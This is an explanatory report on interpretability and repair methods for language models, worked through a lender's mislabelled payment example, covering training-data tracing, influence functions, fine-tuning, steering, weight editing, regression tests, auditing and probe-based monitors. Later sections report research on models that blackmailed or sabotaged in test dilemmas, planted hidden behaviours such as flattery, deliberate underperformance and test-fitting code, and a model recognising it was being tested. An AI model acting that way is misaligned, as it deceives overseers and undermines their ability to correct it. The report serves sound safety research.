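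testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related point in reply to Goodfire. One of the original reasons for this research was that models can behave in unexpected and harmful ways in situations their developers never tried. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on ordinary text may not hold for a strange prompt, and this applies whatever the model's size.

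Smaller models are only somewhat easier to read. They have fewer neurons, so an engineer can check a larger fraction by hand, and Anthropic's replacement model was more accurate for the company's 18-layer research model than for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But even the smallest Gemma 3 needs about 14,000 neurons on each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged, which is too many for anyone to review for every payment in a year of bank records.

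How much this matters depends on what the lender wants to claim. To show that a "consumer lender" neuron contributed to the "Northway" mistake, it needs a successful intervention on that neuron but doesn't have to explain most of the model. But to show from the internals that no part of the model uses an applicant's sex, it would have to account for every part that could use it, including the tens of thousands of poles that nobody yet understands.

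## Finding the cause in training data and repairing the model

Tracing the "Northway" mistake through the model shows the lender which parts of the model produced it, but not where the model learned to associate Northway with loans. To find that source, the lender can search the training data. Correcting the label is a separate step, and the options range from adding a sentence to the prompt to changing the model's parameters.

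### Matching an output to training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds which passages of a model's response appear word for word in its training data. For the Allen Institute for AI's 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

It does this with a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. All the places where "Northway Savings" occurs are next to each other in the list, as they would be in a dictionary. A search that repeatedly halves the list needs only about 42 steps to find them among 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace then works as follows:

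1. From each position in the response, it finds the longest stretch of text that also occurs in the training data, and drops any stretch contained in a longer one.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, meaning those made of many or unusual tokens. A response of 458 tokens, the average in the team's test, would have 23 of them.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the prompt and response as a whole.

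The search took 4.46 seconds on average, on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no GPU. Search time depends on the amount of training text and the length of the response, so a 1-billion-parameter model would be no faster to trace than a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same text.

A match is weak evidence of cause. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as the reason for an output or as support for it. Small changes can also hide the source. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), *OLMoTrace* did poorly on code snippets longer than 15 tokens because the test renamed the variables, and each new name interrupted the match. The many names and amounts in bank records would probably cause similar trouble.

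The lender has a more basic problem because its disputed output is just "loan repayment", two words that occur in a huge number of documents. The lender would learn more by searching the training text for "Northway" and reading what the matching documents say about the company.

### Estimating the influence of each example

A training example can affect an output without sharing any words with it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model translating a short English text about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. One of the most influential training examples was a passage about a singer's career that alternated between English and Chinese sentences.

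*Influence functions* estimate how an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more. They use gradients, which here measure how the model's error changes as each parameter changes. Suppose the lender fine-tuned the model on its own labelled records and wants to know which of them made "loan repayment" more likely for Northway. The simplest estimate considers a single training step on example *z*:

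$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_z$$

Here *L*_test is the loss for the disputed answer, which falls as the answer becomes more probable, and *η* is the size of the training step.

In a model with only two parameters and a step size of 0.1, the disputed answer might have the gradient (0.6, −0.2) and a training record about "Northgate Loans" the gradient (0.5, 0.1). Their dot product is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.28, so training on that record lowers the loss on the disputed answer by about 0.028 and makes the mistake more likely. A record about a savings bank, with the gradient (−0.3, 0.4), gives −0.26 and makes the mistake less likely. TracIn adds up such products over several versions of the model saved during training.

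The full influence function also accounts for the rest of the training data:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla M^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_z$$

*M* is the quantity of interest, such as the loss for the disputed answer. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters change. In directions where it curves sharply, the other examples keep the parameters from moving far, so multiplying by the inverse of *H* reduces the estimated effect of any single example.

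*H* has one entry for every pair of parameters, which is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters and 77 times as many for one with 70 billion, so nobody calculates it directly. K-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of *H* with two smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this cuts the number of entries from 281 trillion to 34 million.

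Gradients also require a lot of storage and computation. At two bytes per parameter, one example's gradient takes 16 gigabytes for the smaller model and 140 for the larger. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compresses each gradient to 64 numbers per layer, and describes an earlier method, LoRIF, that scaled this kind of attribution to 70 billion parameters. Compression saves storage, but a deployer still has to compute each gradient once, which takes about as much computation as training on that example once. Scoring an entire training corpus would therefore take roughly as much computation as training the model again. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small encoder to imitate the influence rankings, so that a deployer can score large datasets without computing every gradient.

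It is less certain whether high scores identify the right examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier tests on pretraining data did not check whether high-scoring examples had the property that mattered. An example can score highly because it shares some other feature with the disputed record. For instance, a Northgate Loans record might score highly because of its "standing order" wording and have nothing to do with the confusion about the name.

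### Who has the data

Both methods need the training data, but Mozilla's review of open releases found that developers of open-weights models rarely publish a full account of it. A lender that downloads a Qwen or Llama model can read every parameter but cannot search the text it was trained on.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated OLMoTrace on models up to OLMo 2 32B. The method should work on bigger models if someone indexes all their training data. The European Open Source AI Index, updated in August 2026, lists the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, and BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion. BLOOM's training corpus, ROOTS, already has its own search tool. But the index grades several kinds of openness separately, so a deployer should check that it can obtain all the training data before relying on either model for this kind of tracing.

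The lender does have its own fine-tuning records, and influence estimates take little compute at that scale. Suppose it has 20,000 records of 60 tokens each. At about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, an Nvidia H100 chip running at a realistic speed would take under three minutes to compute the gradients for an 8-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 21 minutes of chip time, spread over several chips.

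The lender can also check the answer by removing the 100 highest-scoring records, repeating the fine-tuning from the original weights, and seeing whether the mistake disappears. This check is rarely possible with pretraining data. Because two training runs can differ by chance, the lender should compare the result with a run that leaves out 100 random records instead. If the mistake was present before fine-tuning, the cause is in data that the lender probably can't get, and it will have to repair the model without knowing the source.

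### What each repair needs

The table gives the approximate memory needed for the model itself, excluding activations. Storing a parameter takes two bytes. Full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the usual software also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages.

| Repair | Access | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
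| Change the prompt or retrieved text | API | None beyond normal use | None beyond normal use |
| Add a rule outside the model | The model's outputs | None | None |
| Fine-tune with a small adapter | Weights, or the provider's fine-tuning service | 16 GB, plus the adapter | 140 GB, plus the adapter |
| Fine-tune fully | Weights | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Steer | Weights, and control of the serving software | 16 GB | 140 GB |
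| Edit the weights | Weights | 16 GB, plus statistics for the edited layers | 140 GB, plus statistics for the edited layers |
| Remove knowledge by further training | Weights | As for fine-tuning | As for fine-tuning |

Because an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, full fine-tuning needs at least two of them for the smaller model and fourteen for the larger, and more in practice. This is the clearest advantage of a small model at the repair stage, whereas size makes almost no difference for the first two repairs.

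### Repairs that leave the weights alone

The lender could add "Northway Savings is a savings bank" to its prompt. This takes a minute, works with closed models, and is easy to reverse. But it corrects only one name, and the next savings bank with a misleading name will cause the same mistake. A more general instruction, such as "ignore the company's name", might fix more records but would also remove a useful clue from the rest.

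Another option is to look up each payee in a register of financial companies and insert the entry into the prompt. This covers far more names, but it fails if the lookup returns a similarly named company or an old entry. The inserted text may also have no effect on the model's output. Prompts that worked before need testing again if the provider updates a closed model.

A rule outside the model is easier to audit. For example, the rule could send a record to a person when the payee is on a list of savings banks and the label is "loan repayment". An auditor can read the rule, test it and count how often it applied. The rule should not overwrite the label, because Northway may also make loans, and some customers' payments to it will be real repayments. The rule will also miss names that are not on the list, and abbreviations such as "NWAY SAV".

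### Fine-tuning

If the mistake affects a whole class of records, the lender may want to train the model on corrected examples. It can adjust every parameter or train a small *adapter*. In the common method LoRA, the original matrix *W* stays fixed and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

*W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it has 16.8 million entries. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they have 131,072 entries in total, or 0.8% as many. The adapter is a separate file, so the lender can switch it off, store each version and show an auditor exactly what it changed.

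Training on a few hundred corrected savings records could easily teach the model to label too many payments as savings. The training set therefore also needs real loan repayments, preferably to companies with similar names.

Narrow training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the task. *ClawSafety* (2026) summarises a Nature paper by Betley and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning models to write insecure code made them misbehave on unrelated topics. Training on corrected bank labels is much less likely to have this effect than training on deliberately bad code. A lender has more reason to worry if it fine-tunes on customer chats that include some poor advice.

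Attempts to prevent this kind of damage may only hide it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on bad security advice presented as teaching material. When a prompt contained a trigger, models trained on answers from another source gave misaligned answers up to 29.8% of the time. Models trained on answers they had generated themselves gave no misaligned answers, with or without the trigger. A lender could miss such a fault if its test records look different from its training records.

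Tests for serious failures can also miss milder damage. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models trained to follow a written character showed no egregious misalignment on a standard test, but 15% to 40.5% of their answers were subtly misaligned, compared with 1% for gpt-oss-20b.

### When training fixes only the test

Some of Anthropic's older models, when tested in fictional dilemmas, would blackmail an engineer or sabotage research to reach a goal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

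Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well cut the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because the test then stops revealing a problem that mostly remains.

They got the same improvement on the test by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations, which looked quite different from the test, worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better in an older version of the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles,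 the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Other experiments had similar results. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that misbehaviour rates in two open 32-billion-parameter Qwen models fell from 54% to 7% and from 68% to 5% after the models were trained on documents explaining the reasons for their rules. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that training on reasons also generalised better in 4-billion-parameter models, on simpler behaviours such as putting an answer in a box.

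Despite results like these, generalisation is still unreliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) suggests that part of the difficulty is inherent, because what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. In its experiments, models imitated a safe teacher and an unsafe one about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher much less well than the unsafe one.

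Automating repairs still leaves doubt about whether they hold outside the tests. In August 2026, Anthropic described a system in which Claude found and tested its own training methods for ten kinds of failure. According to the German trade article *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, scores improved on the benchmark for each failure without a loss of general ability. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that such tests are only proxies for real behaviour, and that the team did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

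A mislabelled payment is a much narrower fault than a willingness to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for some narrow problems, so the lender can reasonably train on records like the one that failed, but it needs more than tests on similar records to show that the repair worked. Adding a short reason to each training label, such as "the payee holds deposits and the customer can withdraw the money", might help the model label payments to other banks correctly. The lender would have to test this, because it extrapolates from experiments on behaviour to a labelling task.

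### Steering

Steering changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights as they were. The engineer picks a direction *v* and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream at some layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A negative *α* suppresses the concept that *v* represents. Steering adds negligible computation for a model of any size, but most API customers can't do it. The main difficulties are finding a direction that has the intended effect and choosing an *α* large enough to change the output but small enough to keep the text coherent.

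*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, whose labeled features seem a natural source of directions, on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best overall, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were far behind at both sizes. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that sparse autoencoders also generally failed to beat simpler methods in other practical uses, such as lie detection.

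Choosing the right feature is part of the problem. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that affect the output. When they removed features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

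Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example of how feature labels can mislead. Researchers asked a model the colour of grass and found two active features that seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to be about numerical colour codes. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

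The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the effective feature from groups of three to five similar-looking features. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature. Adding information about each feature's connections to later features improved the score to 0.381, which is still poor. A lender looking for a "consumer lender" feature should therefore expect some candidates to have no effect, and should test each one on its own records.

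A steering direction that works would apply to every record, including genuine loan repayments. The lender would therefore have to steer only on selected records, and the rule that selects them might fix the problem without steering. Steering has been more useful for investigation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour on the company's tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, so researchers steered the model against recognising that it was being tested.

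Engineers can also use a direction to check fine-tuning data before training. Barez and colleagues describe *persona vectors*, directions for traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Engineers can compare training examples with a persona vector to flag those likely to strengthen the trait.

### Editing the weights

Weight editing aims to change one fact permanently without retraining. Its best-known early method, ROME, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). ROME treats the last matrix of an MLP as a memory. A list of activations that stands for the subject, the key *k*, goes in, and a list that carries facts about it, the value, comes out. To replace the old value with a new one, *v*, ROME makes the smallest suitable change to the matrix:

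$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

*C* summarises the keys found in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs common ones less.

A small example shows both the edit and its side effect. It omits *C* and uses a *W* with the single row (2, 1). The key for "Northway" is (0.8, 0.6), which gives the value 2.2. The engineer wants −0.8, a change of −3, so the edited row is (2, 1) − 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.4, −0.8), which gives −0.8 for Northway. A company with the key (0.6, −0.8), at right angles to Northway's, keeps its value of 0.4. A company with the key (1, 0), which overlaps with Northway's, has an unintended change in its value from 2 to −0.4.

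MEMIT, from Meng and colleagues' *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2023), spreads the changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once, but unintended changes still add up. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly, the models gradually lost earlier edits and became worse at other tasks, then deteriorated abruptly.

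In principle, larger models should tolerate more edits. Two random keys with *d* entries overlap by about 1/√*d*, so *n* edits disturb an unrelated key by about √(*n*/*d*) times the size of one edit. In Llama 3.1, *d* is the number of neurons per layer, which is 14,336 in the 8-billion-parameter version and 28,672 in the 70-billion-parameter one. A thousand edits would therefore disturb an unrelated key by about 0.26 times the size of one edit in the smaller model and 0.19 times in the larger. Real keys are not random, and the names of financial companies probably overlap far more than this, so the calculation only supports expecting some advantage from size.

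Patching pointed to the MLP at layer 9 in the lender's case, but that may not be the best layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers where a patching method located a fact did not predict where an edit would work best. The choice of layer strongly affected how well an edit worked, but also knowing the patching result for that fact gave almost no further help in predicting the edit's success.

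One explanation is that patching finds where information passes during a run, while an edit can override it at many points along the way. Wang and Veitch (2025) found in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as edits at the supposed location, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the engineer found the cause.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) partly defend localisation. Edits restricted to the parts of a model that look up facts had fewer side effects than edits to parts that merely affect the output, and held up better when the question took a different form. The kind of localisation therefore seems to matter, and a patching result like the lender's does not show whether a part stores a fact or passes it on.

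For a single company name, a weight edit has few advantages over a prompt or a rule. The edit affects every use of the model, produces a matrix of altered numbers that no auditor can interpret, and may not correct the answers to related questions, such as whether Northway makes loans.

### Removing knowledge

Sometimes the lender needs to remove information from the model entirely, for example customers' names that should not have been in the fine-tuning records. *Unlearning* methods train the model further so that it stops producing the unwanted material. Barez and colleagues caution that this may suppress the behaviour but leave the underlying knowledge in the model, so that later fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back.

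Filtering the data before training is more reliable. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, a project in which O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models never acquired the knowledge, so it was hard to draw out with adversarial fine-tuning. Few deployers can pretrain a model, but if the lender has kept the original weights and training records, it can delete the customers' names from its own data and repeat the fine-tuning.

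Deleting some people's personal information could make a model memorise more of what remained, according to experiments by Borkar and colleagues that the survey also covers. So the lender would need to test for leaks about the customers still in the data as well as those it removed.

### Side effects in small and large models

There is little evidence on whether repairs do more harm in small models or large ones, and what exists does not suggest that small models fare better. Barez and colleagues cite work by Rathi and Radford (2026), who filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents out of the training data. The filtering was more effective in larger models, across a hundredfold range of sizes. Because this work concerns training from scratch, it is only weak evidence about repairing a finished model.

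A deployer cannot predict from parameter count how well a repair will hold or what else it will change. The study that The Decoder reports also tried OpenAI's existing Deliberative Alignment method on the two Qwen models, which both have 32 billion parameters. Afterwards, the misbehaviour rate was 14% in one and 48% in the other. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are much harder to fine-tune than comparable open-weights models, according to Barez and colleagues, and the company has not fully explained why.

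### How many cases a regression test needs

A regression test checks whether a repair has broken something that used to work. Developers of large models routinely run such tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tasks, built from known failures, that the company runs on each new model. It adds that no such set can cover every situation.

Suppose the lender's model mislabels 4% of payments, and the lender wants to know if a repair has raised that to 5%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If it tests the old and new versions on separate random samples, each sample needs

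$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\bigl[0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.05 \times 0.95\bigr]}{0.01^2} \approx 5{,}300$$

records, or about 10,600 in total, all labelled by hand. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Running both versions on the same records is far more efficient, because only the records where one version is right and the other wrong carry information. If *b* is the share that the repair breaks and *c* the share that it fixes, then

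$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(b + c)}{(b - c)^2}$$

All three repairs below raise the error rate by one point:

| Records broken | Records fixed | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.2% | about 870 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | about 1,240 |
| 4% | 3% | about 4,300 |

A repair is easier to check when it changes few labels. Random variation between runs also adds to both *b* and *c*, so the lender should run the two versions with deterministic settings if it can.

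With 1,240 records, the lender might find 19 newly wrong and 6 newly right. The test statistic is (19 − 6)/√(19 + 6) = 2.6, above 1.645, so the repair has very probably made the model worse. If the statistic had been below 1.645, the lender could not conclude that nothing had changed, because the test misses a one-point rise one time in five.

Neither formula depends on the model's size, so an 8-billion-parameter model and a 400-billion-parameter one need the same number of labelled records if their error rates and changes are similar. For short payment records, labelling is likely to cost more than running the model.

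An overall error rate can hide damage to a small group. If loan repayments make up 8% of payments, a random sample of 1,240 payments contains only about 99 of them. Detecting a one-point rise in the error rate for loan repayments would take about 1,240 repayments, which would require drawing 15,500 payments at random. The lender should instead sample loan repayments separately, and do the same for any other group that the repair is likely to affect, such as real lenders with "savings" in their names.

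An engineer also has to make the repair without using the 1,240 records. If they try five adapters and keep the one that scores best on those records, that score will be too favourable, and the final check will need records that nobody has used yet.

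## How often the methods find faults

The lender now has an explanation of the "Northway" mistake and a repair. Before relying on the methods behind them, an auditor needs to know how often each method misses a real fault and how often it reports one that doesn't exist. Suppose a method examines 50 faulty cases and 200 sound ones, and reports a fault in 40 of the faulty cases and 10 of the sound ones. It misses 20% of faults and has a false alarm rate of 5%. The auditor needs both figures because a method that reported a fault in every case would miss none, but its false alarm rate would be 100%.

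Measuring either rate requires cases with known answers, which are scarce inside a language model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may behave differently, but the result is one more reason not to judge a dictionary by its labels.

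### Planting a fault

Researchers can more easily test whether the methods find faults in behaviour, because they can create these faults themselves. One group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In March 2025, Anthropic ran such a test on a model whose hidden objective was to exploit weaknesses in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. With only four attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 95% (95% Wilson interval). The teams could not repeat the test because they already knew the answer.

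In a later game, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. Output testing clearly failed here, but access to the models' internals might not have been enough either.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. They taught each behaviour either with conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, producing 56 models in all.

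The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under investigation in every run, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of prompts that made the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
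| Batches of answers whose opening words the tool dictated | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, a program that holds test conversations with models | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only text, so they don't need access to the model's activations. They do need control over its raw input, which many chat APIs don't give. A helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for each tool, and without those prompts the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

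Five of the tools used the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into predicted tokens. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

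### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

Some tools that produced useful evidence in separate tests did not help the agent, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, the hidden behaviour was writing code to fit specific test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

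Other tools distracted the agent. When it steered models towards honesty, they often reported faults they did not have, and the agent then spent its effort investigating those. It also sometimes barely used the tools it had, and never tried the basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A stronger agent might do better, and agents have improved a lot since this test.

Tools that read a model's internals did help in some cases. With chat alone, the agent found one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with either of two text-only tools. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped, while making the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

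These success rates measure only how often the agent found or missed a planted behaviour. All 56 models had one, and the agent was counted as succeeding even if nine guesses were wrong and the tenth was right. The rates therefore do not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

### How far planted faults resemble real ones

A planted fault is probably easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the model separately, and earlier work they cite found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A fault from ordinary training might be spread more widely. The lender's "Northway" error, for example, could come from thousands of unrelated documents about finance companies.

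Even among planted faults, the agent's success rate depended heavily on the training method. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is closer to natural faults, so a vendor's detection rate for one kind of planted fault is weak evidence about any other kind.

The main results also come from a single 70-billion-parameter model. The team released 14-billion-parameter versions based on Qwen 3, but the headline success rates include no comparison between the two sizes, and a fair comparison would need two sizes from the same model family. The results are therefore no evidence that faults are easier to find in small models.

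A deployer could run its own version of the test. The lender might make 20 copies of its model, train ten to mislabel payments to one invented bank, and give all 20 to its validators without saying which were which. If the validators found eight of the ten faults and wrongly flagged three of the ten sound copies, the lender would have rough estimates of its detection and false-alarm rates (the 95% interval for eight out of ten is 49% to 94%). Training 20 adapters costs less for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 70-billion-parameter one, so the test is more practical with a small model.

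### Reading a warning from activations

An audit looks for faults before a model goes into use, while a monitor checks each input or output as it arrives. Many monitors that use internals rely on a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where *x* is the list of activations at one place in the model, *w* holds one weight per activation, *b* is an offset, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

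To build one, an engineer runs labelled examples through the model and saves the activations. Training then adjusts *w* and *b*, leaving the model unchanged, until *p* is high for the faulty examples and low for the others. With only two activations, training might give *w* = (1.2, −0.8) and *b* = −0.5. A record with activations (2.0, 0.5) then scores 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, so *p* = *σ*(1.5) ≈ 0.82. A record with activations (0.5, 1.0) scores −0.7, so *p* ≈ 0.33. If the engineer sets the alarm threshold at 0.7, only the first record triggers the alarm.

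The engineer also has to choose where to read the activations. *PRISM* (2026) read them at the last token of the input to predict unsafe tool calls before the model had written anything. It trained a probe at every layer and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the best layer ranged from just past the middle to near the end, so a layer that works for one model may be a poor choice for another.

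A probe needs almost no extra compute because it reads activations the model has already produced. A successful probe shows that information is present at the probed layer, but Barez and colleagues caution researchers to think carefully about what that implies. The model may not use the information. This matters little for a monitor, which only has to be accurate, but a probe's score does not explain why the model produced an output.

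### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that one output in 1,000 is faulty, and that a probe catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs. Over 100,000 outputs, the result would be:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if *π* is the share of outputs that are faulty, *s* the share of faults the probe catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

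$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Catching every fault would barely change this figure, since 100 correct alarms out of 1,099 is still 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The figure also depends on how common the fault is. If the lender's model mislabeled 4% of payments, 80% of the original probe's alarms would be correct.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time can still be useful. Reviewers would expect to find 95 faults among 1,094 alarms, but only one among 1,094 outputs chosen at random. They would still need to check some outputs at random to find faults that the probe misses.

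Rare faults also make it hard to measure the probe's 95% detection rate. The lender would have to label about 100,000 outputs to collect 100 natural faults. If the probe caught 95 of them, its true detection rate could still be from 89% to 98%. Developers therefore often train and test probes on artificial examples, which may not match the outputs the probe checks in use.

### Plain probes against sparse autoencoders

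A probe can use a sparse autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations. In principle, this should make its warnings easier for people to interpret and perhaps more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a test of this idea on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The task was to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with tricks absent from the training data.

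Plain linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A probe that used one sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Plain probes also got worse when they were given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information needed for the task.

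The features did help the team discover that harmful and harmless examples in its data differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe could have learned that difference instead of harmfulness. The team cleaned the data before comparing the methods, which may have helped the plain probes. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such problems about as well as the features.

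After these results, the DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It adopted *pragmatic interpretability*, which means choosing a task with a measurable outcome and checking whether a method beats simpler ones at it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that researchers can easily fool themselves without such a task. His example of success is the direction that Anthropic used to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests. The researchers found it by subtracting the activations on one kind of prompt from those on another, without trying to understand the whole model.

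In Nanda's experience, sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting causes that nobody had thought of, but they do worse than simpler methods when the engineer already knows which concept to look for. The lender needed suggestions about possible causes when it first saw the "Northway" error, but now that it knows what the error looks like, it should try a plain probe first.

### Monitors in use

In 2025, the Japanese technology company Rakuten began using a sparse autoencoder probe to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to its AI agents so that the company can remove them. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, an account by the supplier, Goodfire, calls this the first known use of its kind by a business.

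For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the probes on invented messages. On Rakuten's real messages, probes using sparse autoencoder features found more of the personal data than probes using raw activations, the opposite of DeepMind's result. The tasks differed, since Goodfire's probes classified each token instead of a whole request, and many messages were in Japanese. In a separate comparison on English-only data, the sparse autoencoder probes had no advantage.

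DeBERTa, a much smaller model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task, matched the sparse autoencoder probe when only exact matches counted and beat it when partial matches also counted. The probe did better against models that were prompted to do the task. It cost a tenth as much to run as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. It also scored 96% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, while the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51% when it answered in words.

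That Llama model only reads the messages, while the main model writes the replies that Rakuten's customers see. A lender that uses a closed model could also run a small open model alongside it to check the text that goes in or comes out. Such a monitor can detect a problem in the text, but it cannot reveal what happened inside the closed model because it has no access to that model's activations.

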